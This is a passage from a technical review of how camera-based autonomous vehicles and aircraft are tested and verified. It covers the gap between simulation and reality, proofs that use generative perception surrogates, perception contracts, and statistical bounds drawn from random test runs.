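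The team also used dynamic time warping, which aligns two trajectories and averages the remaining difference. These averages were much smaller, between 0.90 and 1.39, so the trajectories mostly stayed close and the large deviations were brief. A guarantee depends on the worst moment, so a good average is not enough. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) claims a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for the simulator of the self-driving truck company Waabi, but this score is also based on an average. It equals 100 × (1 − average relative distance) between paired real and simulated trajectories, so a brief but dangerous deviation would barely change it.

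### The same test, different results

The simulator at GoMentum was deterministic, so the differences among its five runs must come from Apollo or from the timing of its connection to the simulator. Other simulators add variation of their own. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that in repeated runs of the CARLA simulator, cars and pedestrians strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average paths. The paper's limit for acceptable variation was 1 centimetre, which CARLA met only when the computer was at most 75 per cent busy and the run ended at the first collision. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may give inconsistent results.

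Better simulators will not remove all of this variation, because the system under test can itself be random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that a robot controlled by a generative model may act differently each time it receives the same instruction in the same situation.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, therefore treat each run as one random draw. They vary a single factor, such as the gap between two parked cars, and run every setting several times. They then estimate the gap at which a driving program succeeds half the time, with an interval that reflects the variation between runs.

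F1 is better described as having some probability of failure than as simply unsafe, since it failed in two of its four track runs. The search at GoMentum simulated each of its 1,294 tests only once, so it may have labelled some risky tests as safe. Most conformance theory also assumes that a system always responds to the same input in the same way, and *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) notes that researchers have studied random systems much less.

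### Failures that do not transfer

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and distinguishes two ways it can mislead testers. A simulator that is too easy hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one that produces failures that would not happen in reality creates false alarms. The near miss in M3 is an example of false confidence. The three safe runs of F1 and F2 look like false alarms, but other runs of the same tests failed, so ordinary variation between runs could explain them.

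A small-scale experiment shows both problems more clearly. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a model car on indoor tracks in four ways: in full simulation, in full reality, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and with virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data (mixed reality). They tested two driving programs, a single network that steered from camera images and a modular program with separate lidar-based perception and planning. The table shows how many runs failed.

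| Program and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated the failure rate in some cases and underestimated it in others, while mixed reality matched the real rate every time. To find the cause, the team gave the modular program the true positions of the obstacles. The program then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, and the difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Perception was therefore the source of the modular program's failures, and the simulator had hidden them by supplying ideal sensor data. Mixed reality needs a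 real car and a track, so it cannot replace a search over thousands of tests.

Developers at several companies similarly said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. This may partly explain why the GoMentum tests transferred to the real car as well as they did, since most of the violations there seem to have been planning failures.

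### Simulators built from real images

Neural rendering is meant to close the perception gap by generating camera images from recordings of a real place. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) used one such technique, Gaussian splatting, in *Cam2Sim*. It represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They tested a steering network on a full-size Volkswagen on a 450-metre street in Munich, and it completed all three runs. In simulation, the network failed all three runs with ordinary CARLA images, after less than a quarter of the route, but completed all three with the Gaussian splatting images.

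The pass-or-fail results therefore matched reality, but the paths matched less closely. With the new images, the simulated car was outside the expected driving corridor at 67 per cent of the recorded positions, by an average of half a metre. Its path differed from the real one by 2.22 metres in Fréchet distance, which resembles the Skorokhod distance but does not penalise shifts in time. The real car never failed on this street, so the test cannot show whether the simulator would reproduce a real failure.

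*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares four neural simulators by giving their images to the same driving planner. The planner's average trajectory error was 0.76 metres with real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres with simulated ones. The planner did not control the car, so small errors could not build up as they would in a closed loop.

### Correcting for the gap

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the amount of real driving that a test programme needs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, recreate real drives in a neural simulator, so that each real result has a simulated partner, and then simulate many extra scenes. Their estimate of the real average is

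real average + β × ( simulated average over the extra scenes − simulated average over the paired scenes )

where β depends on how closely the simulated and real results correlate. If the simulator always makes distances one metre too large, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

The correlation was 0.995 for the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. Combining 138 real drives with 781 extra simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives would have alone. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations barely helped.

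Across the 23 runs at GoMentum, the correlation between the closest distances in simulation and on the track is about 0.5. Comparing this with Luo and colleagues' result is not quite fair, because they recreated drives that had already happened, while the GoMentum team had to reproduce simulated tests with a hand-started dummy. The Sim2Val method estimates averages rather than rare extremes, and it assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions of interest. The GoMentum tests do not meet this assumption because they were chosen for their danger.

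Robotics researchers have begun to use world models as simulators. A world model is a network that predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the success rates of eight robot-control programs in a world model correlated at 0.989 with their real-world scores. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six programs, each tested in 90 sessions, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a world model with extra information about the scene's state raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885.

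These are correlations between average success rates, so they show that world models can rank programs well, but not that an individual run would end the same way in reality, which is what a search for counterexamples needs. Predicted success rates can also correlate highly with real ones while being consistently too high or too low. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight versions of a program correctly but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. *PlayWorld* also describes hallucinated successes, in which the predicted video shows the robot completing a task that it would fail in reality, so a falsification search would record the run as safe.

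## Proofs for camera-based control when a generative model replaces the camera

To prove something about a camera-guided vehicle rather than only test individual runs, researchers need a model of what the camera might show in each position. No equation gives the image of a real runway or street, so they train a network, called a perception surrogate, to generate the images and put it in the camera's place. Because the whole loop then consists of networks and equations of motion, a program can compute where the vehicle may go.

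### Bounds on a network's output

A neural-network verifier takes a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every output. Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of a line, with x between 0 and 3. A network with a single ReLU neuron computes a correction h = max(0, 2x − 2), and the vehicle's next offset is x − h/2. The next offset must be at most 2.5 metres.

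| x | 2x − 2 | h | Next offset, x − h/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −2 to 3 |
| 0 to 1 | −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

For the whole box, the upper bound is 3 metres, so the verifier cannot confirm the requirement. The bound is loose because the calculation treats x and h as independent. It allows x = 3 together with h = 0, although the correction at x = 3 is always 4. Splitting the box into three excludes most of these impossible combinations. The upper bounds in the last three rows are all 2 or less, so the requirement holds for every x between 0 and 3.

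A verifier can compute a tighter range by tracking how h depends on x. From x = 1 upwards, the neuron computes exactly 2x − 2, so the next offset is x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range over the whole box is therefore 0 to 1. Practical verifiers enclose each neuron's output between straight lines that depend on the inputs, and they split a box when the resulting bounds are still too loose.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in practice, because the number of boxes can double with every input or neuron the verifier has to split. The problem's NP-completeness, however, does not prove that every algorithm needs exponential time.

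### The wrong set of images

Network verification usually takes a box of slightly altered copies of one image as its input, which is a poor stand-in for "all runway images". If an aircraft moves half a metre sideways, the centreline shifts in the image and pixels along its edges change from dark to bright, which takes the image far outside the box. The box also contains countless speckle patterns that no camera would produce. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) similarly object in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that many real changes in an image have only a few dimensions, a structure that per-pixel limits do not capture.

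Dividing the space of all images into small boxes isn't feasible either. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 values, and splitting each value's range in two would give 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10^38.

### A generator for runway images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Katz, Corso and colleagues, describes images through the few quantities that produce them. The test case is a small network, similar to Boeing's TaxiNet, that steers an aircraft moving at 5 m/s using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

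The team trained its surrogate as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks compete. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from the training images, which came from the X-Plane flight simulator. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, along with two latent numbers between −1 and 1. The latent numbers have no fixed meaning, but they let the generator produce different images for the same position and heading, for example with or without a dash of the centreline in view.

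This generator was too complex for the verifier, so the team trained a simpler network to imitate it. They also tried training a simple generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the dashes. A proof using that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

The last step was to connect the simplified generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128. It outputs the estimated position and heading, and a fixed rule computes the steering angle from them.

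### From 16,384 cells to a guarantee

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions (up to 11 metres to either side) and headings (up to 30 degrees either way) into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell:

1. The verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce, over every state in the cell and every pair of latent numbers.
2. The equations of motion turn these into a range of next positions and headings.
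3. The program records every cell that overlaps this range as a possible successor.

For example, one cell covers positions between 3.95 and 4.13 metres from the centreline and headings between 1.88 and 2.34 degrees towards it. If one step lasts a second, an aircraft in this cell moves between 0.16 and 0.20 metres closer, to between 3.75 and 3.96 metres from the centreline. That range is only 0.21 metres wide, but it touches three columns of cells with a total width of 0.52 metres. From then on, the program has to allow for the aircraft being anywhere in those cells.

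The links between cells are enough to prove two properties. To show that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks all cells more than 10 metres from the centreline as unsafe, then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked cells are safe. To find where the aircraft ends up, the program follows the links forward from a set of initial cells.

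The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the edges if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, in which case it probably has no time to turn. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks over time. After 16 seconds, the set settles on a small region near the centre, which the aircraft then never leaves.

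### What the taxiing proof covers

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. All 10,000 of its training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof does not extend to other airports, other weather, or a crossing like the one where Boeing's TaxiNet lost the centreline. The team also restricted the latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. This removed 36 per cent of the possible pairs from the proof.

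Nobody can prove that the generator produces every realistic image, so the team measured how well it covers the training images. For each training image, the verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Turning one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of training images whose closest match is within a chosen distance.

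Recall is useful for comparing generators, and it was clearly worse for the one that left out the dashes. But the proof does not cover a real image that is only close to a generated one, and recall does not account for situations missing from the training images.

### Two sources of looseness

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the taxiing analysis in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* and found that the reachable set settled after 22 seconds, not 16. They also found two reasons the set was larger than necessary. The original method combines the range of steering angles with the range of positions as if the two were independent, the same mistake as combining x = 3 with h = 0 in the hand calculation. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

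The method analyses the equations of motion together with the networks, which keeps the link between state and steering angle. It can also analyse two control steps together and round only once.

| Method | Reachable cells after two steps from one cell | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Link kept, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
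| Link kept, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

Analysing two steps together took 77 times as long as analysing them one at a time, but the extra precision matters when there is little room for error. With cells twice as wide in each direction, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, starting from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32×32-pixel greyscale image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. A GAN with four latent variables replaces the camera, and a grid divides the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s.

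Simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells. For the rest, analysing one step at a time proved none safe, even with the car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at 0.3 m/s. In one step, a twentieth of a second, that car covers 1.5 centimetres, a fortieth of a cell, but the program rounds this up to include the whole neighbouring cell. After about a hundred steps, the analysis can no longer rule out that the car has reached the obstacle.

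Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. The team then lowered the braking system's update rate to 10 per second. This made the car slightly less safe, but the undecided share fell from 39 to 7 per cent because the car moved further in each step and rounding mattered less. A large undecided region may therefore be due more to the verifier's imprecision than to the car's behaviour.

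### How the remaining cells were decided

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all 10,000 cells for the same networks at the original 20 updates a second. Their procedure applies several analyses in turn, each only to the cells that earlier ones left undecided.

| Analysis | Method | Cells decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
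| Falsification | simulates thousands of random starts and latent values per cell | 3,464 unsafe |
| Forward analysis | bounds the reachable states step by step | 2,208 safe |
| Refinement | tightens the bounds and splits the cell | 551 safe |
| Symbolic analysis | bounds several steps at once | 3 safe |
| Backward analysis | works back from a collision to the states that could lead to it | 3,774 safe |

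Falsification comes first because it takes little compute and a proof attempt on an unsafe cell would be wasted. One confirmed collision is enough to label the whole cell unsafe, even if it also contains safe starting states.

Forward analysis has to track the car for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, and its bounds grow looser over time. Adding backward analysis reduces the number of forward steps needed. The program computes forward bounds only up to an intermediate step, then over-approximates the set of states from which the car could still crash in the remaining time. If that set does not overlap the forward bounds at that step, the cell is safe.

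Of the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left undecided, 3,867 turned out to be safe and one was unsafe. Treating every undecided cell as unsafe would have ruled out 59 per cent of all the safe cells.

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe even with perfect perception. Under full braking, this car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. For about 32 per cent of the combinations of distance and speed in the grid, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes fully from the first moment. The unsafe cells make up 35 per cent of the grid, so the controller and its perception account for only a small share of them.

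The analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, about 1,030 of them on the cells that had been undecided. Akinwande and colleagues list 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give that figure for the easier version with 10 updates a second, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The word "proof" also needs a technical caveat, because the verifier works with rounded numbers and the team does not claim that its bounds allow for every rounding error.

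### Colour images and attention layers

A colour image has three times as many values as a greyscale one. Akinwande and colleagues could not analyse the existing colour GAN, because the problem did not fit in an H100's memory. Using their own, much smaller surrogate, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825 cells. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

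They also had to simplify the network that the car uses to estimate distance. In the original colour version, this network contains attention layers, which calculate from the image how much weight to give each part of it. These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the same image, and verifiers cannot yet bound the result both tightly and efficiently. The team therefore used convolutional layers, which apply the same fixed weights everywhere in the image. They compared the computation needed to verify each network on a small block of cells, with a limit of 10 GPU-hours per network.

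| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

Among networks of similar size and accuracy, using attention more than halved the number of cells proved safe. The largest network was by far the most accurate and the hardest to verify, so an engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may get a car that estimates distances less accurately. Even the largest network is tiny compared with current vision models.

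### GANs and world models as surrogates

The verifier has to consider every value in the range of a GAN's latent inputs, but nobody knows what conditions that range represents. The proof leaves out real variation if the range is too narrow, but making it too wide loosens the bounds because the surrogate then produces images that no camera would.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent numbers, so its world model produces exactly one image for each state. The paper compares this model with GANs on a braking problem and three standard control problems, with requirements written in STL. For each box of starting states, the verifier computes a range that contains the robustness of every possible run. If the whole range has the same sign, the verdict is conclusive. The ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower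 with the world model than with the GANs, and the world model's images were closer to the camera's.

Part of that advantage comes from proving less, because a proof with one image per state does not cover a change in the light or a different obstacle in the same place. Verification also remains hard without latent numbers. On a version of the braking problem with four varying quantities, 56 per cent of the starting conditions were still undecided after the 800-second budget.

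Geng and colleagues also train the model partly on the controller's reactions, so that the controller acts on a generated image as it would on a real one. This improved the match between simulated and real runs on most of the problems. If these reactions count too heavily in training, however, the model overfits to the controller and generates much less accurate images, even though the controller still responds to them correctly.

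The stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues keeps the variation but gives it a physical meaning. In the colour braking problem, the model's only latent variable is the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. The team trains the model on images alone, without using the controller.

| Surrogate | Images for one state | What the verifier has to bound besides the state |
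| --- | --- | --- |
| GAN | many | latent numbers with no physical meaning |
| Deterministic world model | one | nothing |
| Stochastic world model | many | physical quantities, such as the height of the sun |

The stochastic model also reproduced new images more accurately. Its structural similarity scores, out of a maximum of 1, were 0.713 on grey braking images and 0.823 on colour ones, against 0.449 and 0.489 for the GANs, which have at least 14 times as many parameters. The colour comparison somewhat favoured the world model, which received the true height of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latent numbers stayed in the middle of their range. On the simpler runway images the gap was small, with 0.904 for the best world model and 0.855 for the best GAN.

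### The missing link to the camera

A proof about a surrogate carries over to the vehicle only if, for every image the camera might record, the surrogate can produce that image or one that leads to the same action. No formal result establishes this for any of these trained surrogates, and all three teams that worked on the braking problems say that their guarantees apply to the surrogate system. Their images also came from simulators, so the gap between simulation and reality, which was large in the GoMentum tests, adds a second source of uncertainty.

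The usual approach is to measure how faithfully the generative model reproduces the camera's images. Similarity scores and average errors can show that one model is better than another, but they don't bound the error on the worst image. Comparing whole runs is more informative. Geng and colleagues ran the braking loop from 20 starting states, once with recorded camera images and once with generated ones, and the states differed by an average of 4.45 per cent of their range. A proof that the car stops with a smaller margin than that would give little assurance about the loop with real images.

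### Perception contracts

A perception contract leaves out the images altogether. For each true state, it gives a set of estimates that the perception system may report. For example, a contract might allow any estimate between 95 and 106 metres when the runway is 100 metres away. A valid contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** the real perception system's estimates always lie within the set.
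- **Correctness:** the vehicle meets its requirement for any estimates within the set.

If both correctness and conformance hold, the real system meets the requirement. Correctness involves only the controller and the equations of motion, so existing tools can prove it. An early version of the idea, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), adjusts the size of the sets to keep the control program safe and checks this with software-analysis tools. Conformance involves the camera and the network, and engineers can only test it on data.

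*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies contracts to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. The program begins with a wide range of lighting conditions. Whenever the proof fails, it divides the starting positions more finely and discards the lighting in which the estimates are worst. After 12 rounds, it had a contract loose enough to fit most of the estimates and tight enough for the proof.

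Most of the discarded conditions were very dim or very bright, but the program also discarded some with nearly normal light, in which glare from a low sun hid the runway's features. The aircraft violated the requirement in eight of ten random landings under discarded conditions and in none of 30 landings under the remaining conditions.

Conformance was the weak point. In the sample used to build the contract, 92.4 per cent of the estimates lay within the sets. In the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of 30,000 did, so an average of about 14 per landing fell outside. One of the landings also left the region that the program had computed as reachable. The condition for the proof therefore did not hold, even though these landings succeeded. These figures also apply only to images from the same distribution. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper,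 Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by collecting data in the new environment and estimating the probability that its model of the perception errors still holds there. A low probability reduces confidence in the safety result.

A contract can also help while the vehicle is moving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse the contract, so that an estimate from the camera gives a set of possible true states. The car then acts on the riskiest state in the set. This correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios in which it had violated its safety requirement while following another car. The corrected scenarios took only 2.8 per cent longer on average to finish. Miao, Darir and Mitra attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance.

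### Physical latents and known geometry

A guarantee is easier to judge when the latent numbers have a physical meaning, although the generated images still differ from real camera images. An engineer can compare "safe for any height of the sun" with the place where the car will drive, but cannot tell what weather "safe for all latent values between −0.01 and 0.01" covers. Omissions are also easier to see, since a model that varies only the sun clearly does not cover rain. The proof is cautious in one respect, because it allows the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead between two images.

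Engineers can sometimes derive the images from geometry instead of training a generator. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a Gaussian-splatting scene, like the one in the Munich driving tests, and computes lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. The bounds are certain to contain every image the scene can produce within that range, but the scene itself is still a reconstruction from photographs.

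Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, go further for flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. They calculate the image from the object's shape and the camera's properties, and use it to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angle with a guaranteed maximum error. The guarantee can apply to real black-and-white images, and the network's estimates stayed within the guaranteed error on real camera images of a traffic sign. It holds only if the whole object is in view and the real image differs from the calculated one by a limited number of pixels. Engineers still have to measure whether images taken in rain or at dusk stay within that limit.

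## Guarantees from random samples: what a number of test runs can establish

Random testing runs the complete system, including the simulator's images, whereas a proof about a perception surrogate uses a model in place of the camera. An engineer draws conditions at random from a stated distribution, runs the system under each one, and calculates from the results how high the system's failure probability could still be.

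### When every run passes

Suppose a system fails each run with the same unknown probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001 or more, this is at most 0.999^n, which drops below 5 per cent when

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

If 2,995 runs all pass, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability p is below 1 in 1,000. The confidence level describes the test procedure rather than the particular system, and means that a system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass all 2,995 runs at most 5 per cent of the time.

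For small p, the required number is close to 3/p. The last column assumes 30 seconds per run, the length of a TaxiNet test.

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs that must all pass | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 2.8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 2,800 years |

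A test with few runs can therefore rule out only high failure rates. In the perception-contract study, none of 30 simulated landings violated the requirement, but the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for tests with some failures. The upper limit is the largest failure probability p at which k or fewer failures in n runs still has at least a 5 per cent chance of occurring. With one failure in 2,995 runs instead of none, the limit rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

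The result also applies only to one fixed version of the system. After retraining, the count of test runs starts again from zero. An engineer who retrains after every failed test and then repeats the test gets another chance to pass by luck each time, so the overall confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

### One in a billion

Aviation needs failure probabilities in the last row of the table. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, puts the traditional target at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.

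They calculate that a system with a failure probability of 1 in a billion per ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough either. For six real programs, they estimate that finding the last bug that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

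In simulation, 10,000 simulators could finish 3 billion 30-second runs in about three and a half months. But the bound would then apply to the simulator, not the real system. If the simulator missed a failure that happens once in a million real runs, the real failure rate would be a thousand times the bound.

Redundancy is another way to reach such low failure rates. If two independent channels each fail less than once in 31,600 runs, both fail together less than once in a billion, and about 95,000 runs without a failure would establish each channel's rate at 95 per cent confidence. Butler and Finelli object that testing cannot confirm that separately written programs fail independently at this level. The same objection seems to apply to two perception networks trained on similar images, since fog could make both fail.

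### Intervals around earlier results

When some runs fail, the results give an interval for the failure rate. For a large number of runs n, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √( s(1 − s)/n ) to either side of the observed failure rate s. The retrained TaxiNet passed 82 per cent of about 4,000 runs, so its interval extends 1.2 percentage points to either side of 18 per cent.

The approximation is poor for small samples, so the intervals for the track runs at GoMentum use exact binomial probabilities. For five failures in eight runs, the lower end of the interval is the failure rate at which the probability of five or more failures is 2.5 per cent, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of five or fewer is 2.5 per cent.

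| Result | Observed share | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original TaxiNet, runs that passed (about 4,000 runs) | 55.2% | 53.7% to 56.7% |
| Retrained TaxiNet, runs that passed (about 4,000 runs) | 82% | 80.8% to 83.2% |
| GoMentum, unsafe tests that failed on the track (5 of 8) | 62.5% | 24% to 91% |
| GoMentum, other tests that failed on the track (1 of 15) | 6.7% | 0.2% to 32% |

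The improvement in TaxiNet is far too large to be due to chance. The track runs provide very little information about how often the car would fail the unsafe tests. Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat repeated runs of a few chosen tests as independent draws.

### SAVER's taxiing test

SAVER is a Python toolbox that calculates how many random samples are needed to check a probabilistic requirement and then checks the results. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests the toolbox on an aircraft steered from camera images by a TaxiNet network. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off course, and taxis for 100 metres at 5 m/s. The requirement is that it finishes within 1 metre of the centreline with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The starting position is fixed, and the randomness comes from noise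 added to every pixel of the camera image.

SAVER scores each run by the final distance from the centreline minus 1 metre. This is the robustness with its sign reversed, so a negative score means success.

One of its two methods uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which covers every possible distance limit at once. For each limit, compare the share of sampled runs that finish within it with the true probability of doing so. The chance that the largest of these differences exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), where N is the number of runs. To keep this chance below β, the user needs

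N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is 7.601 / 0.02 = 380.05, or 381 runs. The simulations took two hours.

The other method, scenario optimisation, looks for the smallest limit that contains every sampled run. If Δ is the permitted failure probability, SAVER requires

N ≥ (1/Δ) × 1.582 × ( ln(1/β) + 1 )

which gives 126 runs for Δ = 0.1. The table shows the numbers for SAVER's three examples, all with β = 0.001.

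| ε and Δ | DKW | Scenario optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (taxiing) | 381 | 126 |
| 0.01 (recognising a handwritten digit) | 38,005 | 1,251 |
| 0.001 (a small test network) | 3,800,452 | 12,510 |

Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the DKW number by 100, while the scenario number grows only tenfold.

The aircraft did not meet the requirement by either method. SAVER then calculated how far to widen the 1-metre limit, which was 0.9 metres with DKW and 1.25 metres with scenario optimisation. About 90 per cent of the sampled runs finished within the DKW limit of 1.9 metres, but the DKW error of 0.1 still applies, so the guaranteed probability of finishing within that limit is only 80 per cent. The guaranteed probability for the scenario limit of 2.25 metres is 90 per cent. Both guarantees hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

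The test also does not prove that the aircraft violates the requirement. Fewer than 90 per cent of the sampled runs finished within 1 metre, but with an error of up to 10 points in either direction, the true probability could be above 90 per cent. To confirm the requirement with this error margin, all 381 runs would have had to pass. With the zero-failure formula, 66 runs without a failure would have been enough for the same conclusion, because the formula tests only a single limit fixed in advance.

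Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues write the noise as N(0, 50) but do not give the brightness scale, so it is hard to tell how severe the noise was. If 50 is the variance, as in their digit example, a pixel typically changes by about 7 units. That is mild if brightness runs from 0 to 255, but it would obscure the image if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

### Why a search's failures are not a failure rate

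All these formulas assume that the tests come from the distribution of interest, an assumption that active sampling breaks by design. Fremont and colleagues spread TaxiNet's starting positions evenly over 2,000 metres of runway, so the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres held 10 per cent of the original distribution. By the end of their cross-entropy search, 79 per cent of the samples came from that stretch. To estimate the original failure rate, each failure there should count as 0.10/0.79 = 0.127 of a failure.

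Suppose that 474 (an invented number) of 1,000 runs from the final distribution fail in this stretch. The raw failure rate is 47 per cent, but after weighting, these failures contribute 474 × 0.127 / 1,000, or 6 per cent.

Runs from rarely sampled areas can affect the estimate more. Outside the three most heavily sampled stretches, the rest of the runway accounts for 70 per cent of the original distribution but received only about 1 per cent of the samples, ten runs here. One failure among those ten counts as 70 failures and adds 7 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, more than the other 474 failures combined. An estimate that depends so heavily on one run is almost useless.

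The cross-entropy sampler also shifts the time of day and the weather, so the weight in the full calculation has to cover the whole combination of values. The sampler's probabilities change as it learns, so a program has to record the ones used for each draw.

S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing does not provide these probabilities. The random walk of Abbas and colleagues needs no formula for the distribution it samples from. In a search of ordinary length, nobody knows the probability of drawing each input, so we cannot divide by it.

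### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses such weights deliberately. The engineer samples dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weights each failure by its nominal probability divided by its sampling probability. On average, this gives the correct failure rate if the sampler can draw every condition in which the system fails.

To avoid very large weights, Dietrich and colleagues draw a share α of the tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from the nominal distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 in the runway example, a failure in the neglected part has a weight of 1.97 instead of 70.

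Weighted failures are no longer simply 0 or 1, so the binomial formulas do not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) )

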